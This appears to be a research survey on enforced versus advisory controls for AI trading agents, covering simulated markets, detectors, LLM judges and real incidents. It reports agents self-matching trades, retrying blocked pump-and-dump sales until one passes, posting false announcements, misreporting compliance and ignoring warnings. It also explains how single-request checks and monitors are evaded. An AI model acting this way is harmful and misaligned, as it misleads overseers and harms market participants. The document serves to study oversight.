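The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller, cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5. In one task, the model had to buy 40 lots (units of quantity) at low cost. In the other, it acted as a market maker, a trader that offers to buy and sell at the same time and tries to earn the difference between the two prices. Each session lasted 12 simulated minutes. Once a minute, the model received the state of the market, its own open orders and completed trades, and the reason for any refused order. It then replied with new orders.

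The prompt contained either the task alone or the task plus one sentence about proper conduct. The researchers combined each prompt with different levels of checking:

- **No gate**, apart from a cap on the account's total position that applied in every session.
- **A per-order gate**, which refused any order that was too large, that would spread the account's orders on one side of the market over a third price level, or that would trade with the account's own order.
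- **An aggregate gate**, which added a cap on the total quantity the account could have on offer on one side.

Both size limits were twice the *reference depth*, the typical quantity that other traders were offering at the best prices. The reference depth was usually 10 lots, making the limits 20 lots. Both gates could also stop new orders from an account that had cancelled more than 90 per cent of its recent orders.

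A *self-match* is a trade in which the same account is both buyer and seller. It does not change who owns the asset, but it adds to reported trading volume. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 14-28* (2014) generally treats isolated, unintentional self-matches as genuine transactions. Firms must have procedures to prevent a single algorithm from producing a pattern of self-matches. US law forbids deliberate self-trading that creates a false appearance of activity.

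Haiku traded in 1,440 sessions. Sonnet traded in 240, all without the per-order gate. The researchers generated each market's random price movements in advance and reused them for every combination of prompt and gate, so they could compare pairs of sessions that differed in only one respect. To calculate the 95 per cent intervals below, they treated whole market paths, not single sessions, as independent.

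TradeGauntlet dropped 118 sessions from the paired comparisons because the model gave at least one unreadable reply. These sessions were unevenly spread. In market making, Haiku had 45 incomplete sessions out of 360 with the reminder and only 4 out of 360 without it, so the comparison between Haiku's two prompts is less reliable than the intervals suggest.

TradeGauntlet also reports that both models ran without step-by-step reasoning, although Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, found that users could not switch Haiku's reasoning off. Zhang, Kweon and Han found that reasoning at each turn largely closed the gap between instruction and enforcement, so the gate might be less necessary for models that reason before each order.

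### What the gate stopped and what it cost

Neither model triggered an alert in the buying task, because an agent that only buys has no sell order of its own to trade with. Haiku completed about 60 per cent of the order, and the aggregate cap still lowered that share by 5 percentage points (interval 0.5 to 10).

In market making, every alert was a self-match, in which the model's new order traded with one it had placed earlier. The table counts two-sided fills, meaning the smaller of the quantities bought and sold:

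| Model | Prompt | Gate | Sessions with a self-match | Average two-sided fills (lots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | Task only | None | 10 of 30 | 22.9 |
| Sonnet | Task only | Aggregate | 0 of 30 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet | With reminder | None | 2 of 30 | 20.4 |
| Sonnet | With reminder | Aggregate | 0 of 30 | 18.7 |
| Haiku | Task only | None | 2 of 120 | 13.3 |
| Haiku | Task only | Aggregate | 0 of 120 | 14.0 |
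| Haiku | With reminder | None | 1 of 120 | 10.9 |
| Haiku | With reminder | Aggregate | 0 of 120 | 10.5 |

Across both prompts, the aggregate gate lowered the share of Sonnet's sessions with an alert by 19 percentage points (interval 9 to 31). It also reduced Sonnet's two-sided fills by 3.2 lots per session (interval 1.9 to 4.3), or about 15 per cent. Judging by the averages in the table, the reduction was about 21 per cent without the reminder and 8 per cent with it. Some of this reduction may be in self-matches rather than in trades with others. A self-match adds equally to purchases and sales, so if the fill count includes self-matches, it overstates how much Sonnet traded with others when there was no gate.

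The gate refused 89 of Sonnet's orders. Of these, 63 broke the limit on price levels, 16 would have been self-matches, and 9 exceeded the aggregate cap. Refusing the 16 self-matches was enough to prevent every alert, so a gate that checked only for self-matches would have worked as well against the misconduct the models showed. Such a gate would probably have prevented fewer fills, though TradeGauntlet did not test one.

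The other checks protect against kinds of manipulation that neither model attempted. A broker that knows nothing about its customers' agents may consider that protection worth the restrictions on trading, but the owner of one well-tested agent may not. How much the checks restrict an agent also depends on how it trades. Sonnet often quoted at several prices and hit the limit on price levels, while Haiku filled about as much with a gate as without one.

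### What one sentence about conduct changed

The reminder lowered Sonnet's alert rate by 11 percentage points (interval 2 to 20). That average appears to include sessions with the gate, where no self-match was possible. In sessions without the gate, those with a self-match fell from 10 in 30 to 2 in 30. The reminder had no detectable effect on Sonnet's fills, with an estimated loss of 0.9 lots (interval from a loss of 2.2 to a gain of 0.4).

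The same sentence reduced Haiku's fills by 2.8 lots per session (interval 2.0 to 3.7), about a fifth, and did not detectably reduce its alerts. Haiku had few alerts to remove, since it traded with itself in only 3 of its 240 sessions without a gate. A general warning can also make an agent more cautious about legitimate trades. Similarly, a prominent sentence about fees made agents in DXRG's live fleet pass up trades their owners wanted.

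For Sonnet, the reminder prevented most self-matches with little or no loss of trades, while the gate prevented all of them but lost more trades. The reminder was a general sentence and the gate enforced several specific limits, so the comparison is not quite between two versions of one rule. A fairer test would compare telling the model not to trade with its own orders with using a gate that enforces only that rule.

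### Why zero alerts can be built in

One of TradeGauntlet's detectors flags accounts with unusually large quantities on offer. The aggregate gate limits the same quantity, so the detector's and gate's settings can together determine how many alerts there will be before any trading starts.

The gate allows an account to have at most *m* times the reference depth on offer on one side. The detector raises an alert only if a group of orders totals at least *k* times the reference depth, and it measures this total after the whole group has arrived. If *m* is smaller than *k*, the alert can never occur:

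1. Take any group of accepted orders on one side. The reference depth may have changed between orders, so let *D* be its highest value at the moments when the orders arrived.
2. When the gate accepted the last of these orders, the account's total on that side, including the new order, was at most *m* times the reference depth at that moment. It was therefore at most *m* × *D*.
3. After that, the group's total can only fall. Trades and cancellations reduce it, an accepted order cannot grow, and no more orders join the group.
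4. The total is therefore still at most *m* × *D* when the detector measures it. An alert needs at least *k* × *D*, which is more.

TradeGauntlet uses *m* = 2 and *k* = 3. With a reference depth of 10 lots, the gate stops the account at 20 lots, but an alert from the detector requires 30. If the gate allowed four times the depth, an account could offer 40 lots and trigger the alert.

The researchers also ran a test script whose orders should trigger this alert. The detector flagged all 40 sessions without the aggregate gate and none of the 40 with it. The gate also prevents self-match alerts, because it refuses every order that would trade with one of the account's own, and the detector reports only such trades.

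A count of zero alerts under such a gate therefore doesn't show whether the detector is accurate, because a switched-off detector would also report zero. It also doesn't show whether the agent attempted the blocked trades. Sonnet still tried to trade with itself 16 times in its gated sessions, but an owner who looked only at the alerts would have concluded that it had stopped trying.

Detectors also fail silently at real firms. The FCA's *Market Watch 79* (2024) describes a firm whose alert for insider dealing required both a large price move and a news story. Nobody had activated the news feed, so the alert could not go off, and the firm did not notice for more than three years. It found the fault only after the FCA asked about suspicious trading that the firm had not reported.

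A detector that regularly produces good alerts can still have a serious gap. At a second firm, a coding mistake meant the detector could miss insider dealing in rarely traded bonds, but it caught enough genuine cases elsewhere that the firm assumed it was working. A firm can check for such gaps by feeding the detector recorded orders that contain known violations, with no gate in front of the detector.

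### Counting attempts as well as alerts

The log of refused orders shows more about an agent's behaviour than the alerts do, but a low number of refusals can also mislead. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ReguSim*, ran trading agents in a simulated market that recorded each order before deciding whether to execute it. They averaged the share of orders refused over all completed sessions and counted a session with no orders as having no refusals. The last column below is a rough estimate that leaves out those inactive sessions:

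| Model | Orders refused, all sessions | Sessions with no orders | Orders refused, active sessions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.9% | 42.5% | 15% |
| Claude Fable | 11.5% | 10.7% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 18.9% | 17.2% | 23% |

GPT-6 Astra has the lowest refusal rate across all sessions, but Claude Fable has the lowest across active sessions. Astra's rate is low largely because it often didn't trade. An owner who compares agents by their refusal rates should therefore also compare how much they trade.

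An agent's explanation cannot reliably replace the log. In an earlier run, a DeepSeek model correctly noted that a share had risen 15.4 per cent, past the market's 10 per cent daily limit. It then submitted a sale at that price and wrote that the order complied with every rule, but the simulator refused the order.

Showing such explanations to a second model may make its reviews less reliable. When Luo and colleagues asked Claude Fable to judge recorded orders, it accepted more forbidden ones if it also saw the trader's reasons. Telling it to check each order against the rules reduced these errors.

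### The cost to ordinary trading strategies

TradeGauntlet's researchers also wrote several simple trading scripts with legitimate goals and ran them under different caps, 100 sessions for each. The changes below are relative to sessions without a gate:

| Scripted trader | Cap at twice the depth | Same cap plus the limit on cancellations | Cap equal to the depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled buyer | No change | No change | Filled 20 percentage points less of its order |
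| Small market maker | No change | No change | No change |
| Large market maker | Traded 1.7 lots more | Lost 9% of its volume | Lost almost all its volume |
| Patient market maker | Lost 31% of its volume | Lost 31% of its volume | Lost almost all its volume |

Halving the cap from 20 lots to 10 nearly excluded the two bigger market makers, which the higher cap had affected only modestly. The large one offered 12 lots at a time, so its orders passed the first cap but not the second. Someone choosing a limit can find where such a sharp change would occur by comparing the limit with the order sizes that legitimate traders normally use.

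The large market maker's loss in the third column came from the limit on cancellations. Market makers cancel orders constantly because they replace their quotes as prices move. In a separate set of runs, the full aggregate gate reduced the large market maker's volume by about 14 per cent over 12 minutes and 75 per cent over an hour, because the limit kept shutting it out. A short test can therefore greatly understate how much volume a control would remove over a trading day.

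Lost volume is an imperfect measure of harm. The patient market maker traded almost a third less under the looser cap, yet its profit did not detectably change, and it held a smaller and less risky inventory. Likewise, Sonnet's 15 per cent loss of fills does not mean its owner would have earned 15 per cent less.

### False alerts on a legitimate market maker

A detector does not block orders, but its false alerts take up staff time. In its 2025 review of trading firms, the FCA found that some had only a few people to investigate and close a large volume of alerts.

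TradeGauntlet's fixed detection rules missed some harmful strategies that an automated search found. When asked to look for such strategies, Sonnet refused in all 240 rounds. Sonnet's self-matches in the ordinary sessions look more like carelessness than an attempt to manipulate the market. A person or another program could still find harmful strategies that the rules miss.

To see whether a different detector would do better, the researchers trained a statistical formula on examples of harmful and legitimate trading. This *learned detector* combined seven features of an account's orders into a score. It flagged all the harmful sessions from the search, but its training examples were of the same general kind, so this result does not show that it would recognise unfamiliar manipulation.

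The learned detector also flagged 15 of 100 new sessions of the large market maker, which was doing nothing wrong, and none of the 400 new sessions of four other legitimate scripts. The researchers had set its threshold to allow false alerts in at most 5 per cent of the legitimate training sessions. The rate across all 500 new sessions was 3 per cent, but for the market maker it was 15 per cent. The market maker also lost volume to the limit on cancellations because it replaced its quotes often.

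TradeGauntlet combined the learned detector with the fixed rules and a third measure, the ratio of orders and cancellations to completed trades. The combination caught no additional harmful sessions and raised the large market maker's false alerts to 23 in 100 sessions. At these error rates, an alert could reasonably prompt a closer look at an account, but a gate that refused orders based on the same score would regularly interrupt legitimate trading.

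The fixed rules raised no false alerts in those 500 sessions, but some of the scripts could never have triggered certain rules. For example, a script that only buys cannot match a pattern that requires both buying and selling. In another test, a small change in how often a legitimate market maker replaced its quotes reduced the number of sessions with alerts from 39 of 40 to none. A low false-alert rate is informative only if the test includes legitimate traders whose behaviour comes close to the forbidden pattern.

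### A small market with home-made rules

The simulator is much simpler than a real exchange. It has one asset and one account under test, and the other traders replenish their orders at a constant size. It therefore cannot show patterns that appear only across several agents' transactions. Its estimates of the cost to scripted traders depend on assumptions about how far large orders move prices.

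The language-model results come from two models made by one company, tested with one wording of the reminder. Each group of 30 market-making sessions with Sonnet used only 15 different market paths, so the direction of its results is more reliable than their exact size. The researchers wrote the gates, the detection rules and the legitimate scripts themselves, and no outside expert checked which behaviour deserved an alert. An agent could pass these rules and still break the law.

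The model calls for all 1,680 sessions cost $18.60 at list prices, and the researchers published their code. So a broker or an agent's developer could run the same kind of test with its own agent, prompts and limits before trading with real money.

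## A market of ten agents: what a check on single transactions misses

TradeGauntlet checked one account at a time, but some harmful schemes need several accounts. In a *pump-and-dump*, people buy an asset, promote it to push up the price and then sell to the buyers they have attracted. Buying, recommending and selling an asset can each be legitimate, so a check on one transaction may find nothing wrong. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general problem for agents. In one of its examples, a hospital agent brings forward several discharges. Each decision is justified, but together they break a rule on how long patients must stay under observation.

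*Your Agent Says Yes* (Li, Su and colleagues, September 2026) describes a simulated market where ten agents traded and sent each other messages. In half the runs, a wallet check reviewed the agents' financial requests before they reached the exchange.

### Ten agents with assigned roles

All ten agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, an older version of the smaller model in TradeGauntlet. They could trade three established cryptocurrencies, bet on prices with futures, and create tokens of their own. The price of a new token depended on the agents' trades, but the established cryptocurrencies followed recorded prices that the agents could not influence.

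The researchers gave each agent a role. One was a "whale" with $500,000, enough to move prices. Others included a promoter with $20,000 and three retail traders with $10,000 each. The prompts told the whale and the promoter to carry out a pump-and-dump, and told the retail traders to trust confident posts. The model still chose the trades, their timing and the wording of messages.

The experiment therefore shows how a scripted scheme fares against a check, not whether agents would devise such a scheme themselves. Evidence on that question is mixed. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, trained a simulated trader to maximise its reward, and the trader learned to increase profit by manipulating the tone of its social media posts. In TradeGauntlet's ordinary sessions, neither model attempted anything that looked like deliberate manipulation.

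Each run lasted 72 cycles. A cycle covered one hour of recorded prices and gave every agent one turn. The researchers used one rising and one falling price history, and ran each twice with the check and twice without it, for eight runs in total.

### Allow, flag and block

The check gives each request one of three verdicts:

- **Allow** lets the request continue.
- **Flag** records a suspicion but also lets the request continue, so it is an advisory control.
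- **Block** stops the request before it reaches the exchange, though the agent can submit a new one.

A language model chooses the verdict. It reads the request, the agent's recent memory, up to five of the agent's own earlier messages, and hints from simple rules about problems such as excessive borrowing. It does not see the agent's assigned role, the messages the agent has received, or the wider conversation among the agents. Li and colleagues limited what the model sees to represent a check on single requests, so their results do not show how well a model with more information would do. The check cannot block or alter messages.

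When the judge blocks a sale, ordinary software withholds it every time, just as Coinbase's servers refuse any order above a cap. But the judge's verdict can be wrong, because it is a probabilistic estimate of whether a request looks like manipulation, whereas Coinbase's servers only compare two numbers.

Li and colleagues do not name the judge's model or measure its accuracy. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested how stable such judges are by asking models whether recorded agent behaviour complied with a written safety policy, then rewording the policy. Three people confirmed that the rewordings kept the meaning. The researchers also swapped a strict policy for a lenient one, which should change many verdicts.

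| Judge | Verdicts that differed when the same prompt ran again | Extra changes after rewording | Changes from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 points | 32.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 points | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 points | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.1 points | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | None | 59.0% |

Almost all the changes in the last column went from "unsafe" to "safe", so the judges responded to what the policy required. But some also responded to its layout. Moving the exceptions into a separate section at the start changed up to 9.1 per cent of verdicts beyond the normal variation between runs. The largest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was not sensitive to rewording, but it sometimes gave different answers to the same prompt.

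A judge can be consistent but inaccurate. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a model judge's verdicts matched its own earlier ones 98.2 per cent of the time but matched the benchmark's scoring only 56.2 per cent of the time. An owner who tests a judge by asking it the same question twice could easily miss this problem.

### What happened to 5,435 requests

The four runs with the check produced 5,435 recorded verdicts. The judge marked 2,878 of the requests as suspicious. It blocked 503 of these, flagged 2,109 and allowed 266. More than four-fifths of the suspicious requests could therefore continue to the exchange.

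| Suspected behaviour | Requests | Blocked | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated manipulation | 961 | 108 | 11.2% |
| Wash trading (trades that only create an appearance of activity) | 745 | 30 | 4.0% |
| Liquidity exploitation (abuse of control over a token's trading pool) | 509 | 138 | 27.1% |
| Pump-and-dump | 452 | 207 | 45.8% |
| Deceptive messaging | 156 | 20 | 12.8% |
| Spoofing (orders that the trader means to cancel) | 41 | 0 | 0% |
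| Front-running (trading ahead of another person's order) | 14 | 0 | 0% |

These rates don't measure accuracy, because the same judge assigned both the category and the verdict, and nobody independently labelled the requests. Suppose a judge marks 100 requests as pump-and-dump and blocks 46 of them. It made the right decision on all 100 if only those 46 belonged to a real scheme, but it let 54 harmful requests through if all 100 did. Either way, it may also have missed harmful requests that it never marked.

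Li and colleagues attribute the gap between 45.8 and 11.2 per cent to how much can be detected from a single request. A large sale by a token's creator looks suspicious by itself, while coordination is visible only when several accounts and their messages are viewed together. This explanation is plausible, and pump-and-dump had the highest block rate in each of the four runs. But the judge may also have applied the "coordinated manipulation" label more loosely, in which case a lower block rate would be appropriate.

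The totals are also a poor guide to how common manipulation would be in a real market. The researchers had told some agents to manipulate prices, and the simulator required every agent to make at least one request per turn. Late in the falling-market runs, most requests only collected trading fees, which lowered the share of requests that looked suspicious.

### A blocked exit that succeeded later

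Li and colleagues reconstructed one episode from a rising-market run. The whale created a token and held about 35 million units, the promoter recommended it publicly, and a retail trader bought some.

In cycle 3 the whale and the promoter each tried to sell, and the check blocked both. It blocked four more sales by the whale in cycles 49 to 52. In cycle 53 the judge flagged the whale's next sale but did not block it. By the end of that cycle the whale's token balance had fallen to zero, and its cash had risen by about $17,000.

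The check blocked four of the five sales in that final series but delayed the exit by only four simulated hours. The judge also classified the last request as liquidity exploitation instead of pump-and-dump, so the 45.8 per cent figure does not include the sale that mattered most.

Blocking the earlier sales did not stop them from affecting other agents either. In cycle 3, the whale and the promoter both falsely announced sales that the check had just refused. The retail trader then sold about half of its tokens and wrote that it had seen the promoters selling.

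The episode does not show that anyone lost money. The retail trader's cash fell by about $4,000 in the cycle when it bought, then rose by about $4,140 when it sold half, and it still had the other half. The whale's final sale also may not have gone through. A flag shows only that the check did not stop a request, and the exchange could still have rejected it. The logs contain balances at the end of each cycle but do not link them to particular requests.

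### Runs with and without the check

The whale gained less in the rising market when the check was on. Its final score, based on the value of its holdings, rose by 5.2 and 8.5 per cent in the two runs with the check, compared with 28.0 and 65.1 per cent in the two without it. The market maker gained in both runs with the check and lost in both runs without it.

This comparison is only descriptive and does not establish that the check protected the market maker from the whale. Each group had two runs, and outcomes varied greatly even under the same conditions. Agents that did well in one run were at most slightly more likely to do well in its repeat. The simulator also updated each agent's score after that agent's turn rather than updating all scores at once. Finally, the original files did not record whether the check was on, so the researchers had to document this separately.

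### Memory, linked accounts and messages

**Memory across requests.** The judge had some memory of the agent's past, but a block applied only to the current request, so an agent could keep trying for a different answer. If a judge has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly letting a sale through, and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 23 per cent after five attempts and 64 per cent after 20. A real judge's errors are probably related. It is unclear from the records why the whale's last sale got a milder verdict.

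Policy engines with memory already exist for single agents. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must refund someone who sent money last week. The engine makes the agent read the transaction list first, then permits a payment only to a sender and for an amount on that list. A language model writes this rule from the user's request before the agent reads any outside text that might contain an attack. An automaton then tracks which steps are permitted. Where code cannot decide a point, the engine can send another model a narrow yes-or-no question. The policies ruled out 93 to 95 per cent of attacks on one benchmark and 62 to 85 per cent on another, even when the attacker fully controlled the agent. *Tether* (2026), a similar engine for coding agents, blocked every attack within its scope and stopped fewer than 5 per cent of harmless actions.

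These engines keep an agent within its instructions, which would not have helped here because the whale was following its prompt. Sapien does not judge whether the user's request is harmful. A market needs rules that apply regardless of what an agent's owner wants.

**Links between accounts.** A rule also has to connect the token's creator with the promoter and the buyers. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) proposes a shared history of actions across different agents and services, because actions that are ordinary on their own can combine into an unsafe sequence. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* records how events led to one another, so that a rule can cover several agents and tools.

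A company could use such a system for its own agents. In an open market, the whale and the promoter might have wallets from different companies, and neither company could see the whole scheme. A supervisor might be able to ask both for records, but *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats how a supervisor can examine many agents at once, without relying on any one agent's account of what happened, as an open question. A public blockchain would show the transfers, but not necessarily that two addresses belonged to people working together.

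**Messages.** Trading records alone are not enough to recognise some conduct covered by European Union law. *Article 91* of *Regulation (EU) 2023/1114* (2023), known as MiCA, covers people who take a position in a crypto-asset, voice an opinion about it in the media and then profit from the effect on its price without disclosing their interest. To recognise this, an investigator needs evidence of the position, the message and the profit, in that order. In the simulation, some of the coordination took place in private messages, which a wallet company would often not have.

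### What to enforce and what to investigate

Software could enforce some rules without deciding whether anyone intended to manipulate the market. For example, an exchange could let a token's creator sell at most 5 per cent of the original holding in any 24 hours. Over the 72 simulated hours, the whale could then have sold no more than 15 per cent. The rule would have to count tokens that the creator moved to other accounts, and it would restrict honest creators just as much.

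After refusing a suspicious sale, the wallet could also require a person to approve any further sales of the same token for the next day. The whale's final sale would then have needed approval. Li and colleagues recommend keeping unresolved risk on record across retries, accounts and assets, without treating each flag as proof of misconduct. The delay should be short, because the price might fall while a seller whom the judge had wrongly blocked waits for approval.

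Human investigators have to judge whether accounts are working together, whether a claim is misleading and whether anyone has suffered a loss. Two researchers independently screened all 576 cycles of the simulation for relevant events, without knowing which runs had the check. They agreed on 563, and a third researcher settled the rest. The researchers then linked events across cycles and applied the pump-and-dump label only if they found control of the token, promotion, another participant's position and a later attempt to exit.

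This work would be hard to do for every flag. The check produced about seven flags per simulated hour from only ten agents. Real agents should trigger fewer each, since most would have no instructions to manipulate anything, but a large exchange has far more than ten accounts. As with TradeGauntlet's false alerts, investigators would need a way to group related flags and start with the most serious.

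The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) already requires firms that arrange or execute crypto trades to combine automated alerts with "an appropriate level of human analysis". Firms must be able to compare orders, including those that a trading platform rejected, so a blocked sale remains part of the evidence. The regulation also recognises that repeated behaviour may become suspicious only as a whole, and that later events can cast doubt on an earlier trade. In its *Guidelines on supervisory practices to prevent and detect market abuse* (2025), ESMA asks national supervisors to combine blockchain records with other market data where possible, and to consider monitoring social media.

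Firms must also keep anyone they report from learning about the alerts. A refusal message that cites a spending cap does no harm, but one that mentions suspected manipulation could tip off the agent's owner. A wallet may therefore need to give a neutral reason for the refusal and record the suspicion in a separate log.

That log has to connect what the agent requested with what happened next. Ren and colleagues list ten kinds of record that a reviewer may need, including the agent's inputs, its memory, its messages to other agents and outside confirmation of its trades. They found no study that recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. Li and colleagues' logs lacked a shared identifier for the request and the resulting transfer, so they could not prove that the flagged sale emptied the whale's balance. A wallet company could add such an identifier to each request before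 the request reached the exchange.

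## When each kind of control is adequate

The cases range from a broker that lost $460 million in 45 minutes to trading vaults that lost half their money over three weeks. The table compares them on the factors that determine whether a warning could have been enough.

| Case | Speed of loss | Chance of reversal | Who received the warning | Who could change the rule | Enforced rule | Failure or gap |
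|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | $460 million in 45 minutes | Knight bore the loss | Staff, by e-mail and on a monitor | The firm | Checks on orders entering the router | No check on orders leaving it |
| Citigroup | $48 million in 15 minutes | Stockholm's exchange let the trades stand | The trader and a covering desk | The firm | Blocks on single stocks; automatic suspensions | No block on the basket's total |
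| Coinbase and Circle | As fast as the caps allow | None for settled blockchain payments | The agent, when a request fails | The customer and the company | Caps on orders or payments | Coinbase sets no default cap; Circle's caps cover two currencies |
| Smart accounts | As fast as the contract allows | None | The agent, when a request fails | The owner and anyone with an upgrade key | Rules in the account's code | An audit found a flaw that let a limited key drain an account |
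| Aave, March 2026 | $1 million in two minutes | Only by refund | A risk firm, minutes later | Chaos Labs' software, within limits; token holders | Cap on each change to a setting | No check on the resulting price |
| DX Terminal Pro | Half of a typical vault in 21 days | None, but owners could pause | The agent, in its prompt | The vault's owner and DXRG | Trade size, slippage and token list | No limit on total losses |
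| Simulated order checks | Not measured | Simulation | The agent, when an order failed | The researchers | Limits on order size, price levels and self-matches | One model filled about 15% less |
| Ten-agent market | Token's creator took out $17,000 in an hour | Simulation | A log | The researchers | Blocks on single requests | Messages and repeated attempts |

In most of these cases, the enforced rules worked as written but the harm came through something they did not measure, so more enforcement of the same kind would have changed little. Aave's contract, for example, limited a setting but not the resulting price, which borrowers depended on.

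The warnings failed for a different reason. At Knight and Citigroup, they reached people early enough to prevent most of the loss, but those people did not act on them. In Li and colleagues' ten-agent market, flags went into a log but not into the agents' prompts.

### Two bounds on the loss

Under an advisory control, the loss depends on how fast money leaves and how long somebody takes to stop it:

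loss ≤ highest loss rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop)

The three times need different remedies. Most of Knight's delay was in deciding to disconnect the router, so clearer instructions would have helped most. Most of the delay at Citigroup came before the trader noticed the error, so an earlier alert to the right person would have helped more. The bound assumes that stopping the agent ends the loss, but any open positions the agent leaves can keep losing value until somebody closes them.

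A spending cap limits outflows whether or not anyone reacts. If the cap is *C* over any 24-hour period, the outflows it covers cannot exceed *C* in a day. If the counter resets at a fixed time each day, they can reach 2*C* in 24 hours, because a 24-hour period can overlap two windows and the agent can use the whole allowance in each. More generally, a period as long as *k* windows can overlap *k* + 1 of them, so outflows in that period cannot exceed (*k* + 1) × *C*.

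A cap on transfers to outsiders does not limit market losses. If an account holds $1 million of ether and the price falls by 10 per cent, the owner loses $100,000 even if the agent makes no payments. The agent can also lose money by trading badly inside the account, and the cap would not count those trades.

### When a cap is worth its cost

Suppose a faulty agent sends out $20,000 a minute. An alert arrives after four minutes, the person on duty takes six to decide, and revoking the agent's key takes another three. With advisory monitoring alone, the loss is 13 × $20,000 = $260,000. An enforced cap of $50,000 in any 24 hours would stop the outflow after two and a half minutes and reduce the loss by $210,000.

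The cap also refuses some payments that the owner wanted. If those refusals cost $12,000 a month, and the agent fails in this way at most once a month, the cap pays for itself when:

monthly chance of failure × $210,000 > $12,000

For the cap to more than break even, the monthly chance of failure must exceed about 5.7 per cent, or roughly one failure every 17 or 18 months. If the counter resets at midnight and a failure spans midnight, the agent could send $100,000. The cap would then save $160,000, and the break-even chance would be 7.5 per cent.

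The result is very sensitive to the stopping time. The table changes only that assumption:

| Minutes to stop the agent | Loss under advice | Saved by the cap | Break-even monthly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $60,000 | $10,000 | None; the cap never pays |
| 5 | $100,000 | $50,000 | 24% |
| 13 | $260,000 | $210,000 | 5.7% |
| 30 | $600,000 | $550,000 | 2.2% |

If someone responds to a failure within three minutes, the cap costs more than it saves, even if the agent fails every month. But an agent also works at night and on holidays, so the owner should base this comparison on the response time during the worst-staffed hour. Citigroup's order went out on a UK public holiday, when another desk was covering for the usual monitors.

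Before switching the cap on, owners can spend a month logging what it would have refused and use the log to estimate the cost of refusals. The chance of failure is much harder to estimate. The cases here can't be used for this, since most of them are known because something went wrong. But given the break-even figure, owners only need to judge whether to expect such a failure more often than once every year and a half. An owner who would be ruined by a $260,000 loss should use the cap even if failure is much less likely than that.

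### When advice is enough

Advisory monitoring is adequate when the owner can bear the losses the agent could cause before the owner stops it. An owner who can afford to lose $50,000 and needs 13 minutes to stop the agent can rely on alerts if the agent cannot lose more than about $3,800 a minute.

DX Terminal Pro's vaults lost money slowly enough for owners to act on an alert. If losses were steady, a typical vault lost a little over 3 per cent of its remaining value each day. Barton and colleagues report that owners could pause their agents or use an emergency liquidation control. An alert at a 10 per cent loss would have arrived after about three days, and an owner who responded a day later would still have had about 87 per cent of the money, before the fee on the final sales.

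A slow response to an alert can be adequate if the action can still be reversed. If a bank holds a payment until the evening, whoever receives the alert has until then to cancel the payment. A blockchain transfer has no such delay. Some dangerous actions also move no money at first. Alqithami's safety checklist gives unlimited token approvals as an example of an irreversible or high-risk operation that an agent should point out before signing. Signing an approval doesn't change the balance, so an alert based on the balance would come only after tokens had been withdrawn.

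The alerts must also be few enough for someone to check. In the ten-agent market, the wallet check raised about seven flags per simulated hour. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take 37 minutes of every hour. One person doing nothing else could keep up with about 16 such agents.

The person who receives an alert needs the authority to act on it. Pausing an agent should require less authority than restarting it, because a mistaken pause usually costs little. The owner can measure the response by sending occasional unannounced test alerts, which also gives a realistic figure for the loss bound.

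Advice is often the only option when a rule needs judgement. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *LIVEMACE*, tested five language models that traded US shares and cryptocurrencies for 30 days, using live prices and simulated accounts of $10,000. The prompt sorted the trading rules into three tiers:

- R0 contained the system's hard limits, such as a maximum leverage of five.
- R1 contained the client's hard limits, such as a maximum of 15 per cent of the account in any one asset.
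- R2 contained the client's preferences.

One R2 preference was to keep between 5 and 15 per cent of the account in cash, unless the agent saw a "high-conviction" opportunity. A program can measure the cash, but it cannot decide whether the conviction is justified. Another preference penalised agents that made no trade for two or more decisions in a row. A gate that can only refuse orders cannot enforce this preference, because each refusal leaves the agent inactive for longer.

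### Why people and models ignore warnings

People who see many false alarms tend to stop checking them, a problem hospitals call alarm fatigue. *Automation bias* is a related tendency to trust a computer's output over other evidence. It can make people miss a problem because the system raised no alarm, or follow a wrong recommendation.

Both tendencies would explain behaviour in the earlier cases. Citigroup's trader overrode 711 pop-up warnings on a desk where they were common, and another firm trusted a faulty insider-dealing detector because its other alerts were good. These incidents show how warnings fail but not how often, and each could have other explanations.

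An agent's own compliance report can encourage automation bias. On 19 April, DeepSeek-V3.2 reported to Zhao and colleagues' system that its holdings of ether and another cryptocurrency, SOL, had both exceeded the 15 per cent limit. It cited the correct rule, explained the order of priority and made three small trades to correct the supposed breach, but a checking program found that there had been none. A busy reviewer might well have accepted the report, since its reasoning was sound and only its figures were wrong. On 2 May, the same model complied with every rule without mentioning any of them. The model's written explanations were therefore a poor guide to whether it had complied.

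Models can also acknowledge a warning without following it. In another part of the test, one copy of a model managed the account while other copies advised it. On 11 May, an adviser to the Qwen3-Max manager proposed halving two purchases and reducing their leverage from 2 to 1.5. The manager cited the advice but still bought with leverage of 2. On 14 April, the Gemini 3.1 Pro manager dropped a planned bitcoin purchase and halved its ether position after its advisers objected. Zhao and colleagues chose these episodes as illustrations, so the episodes do not show which response is more common.

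Evidence from the DXAP fleet covers many more decisions. Barton and colleagues found that stating the liquidation distance did not lead the fleet's agents to choose smaller positions. An owner should therefore count a warning to a model as protection only after seeing it change the model's orders.

### When enforcement is enough

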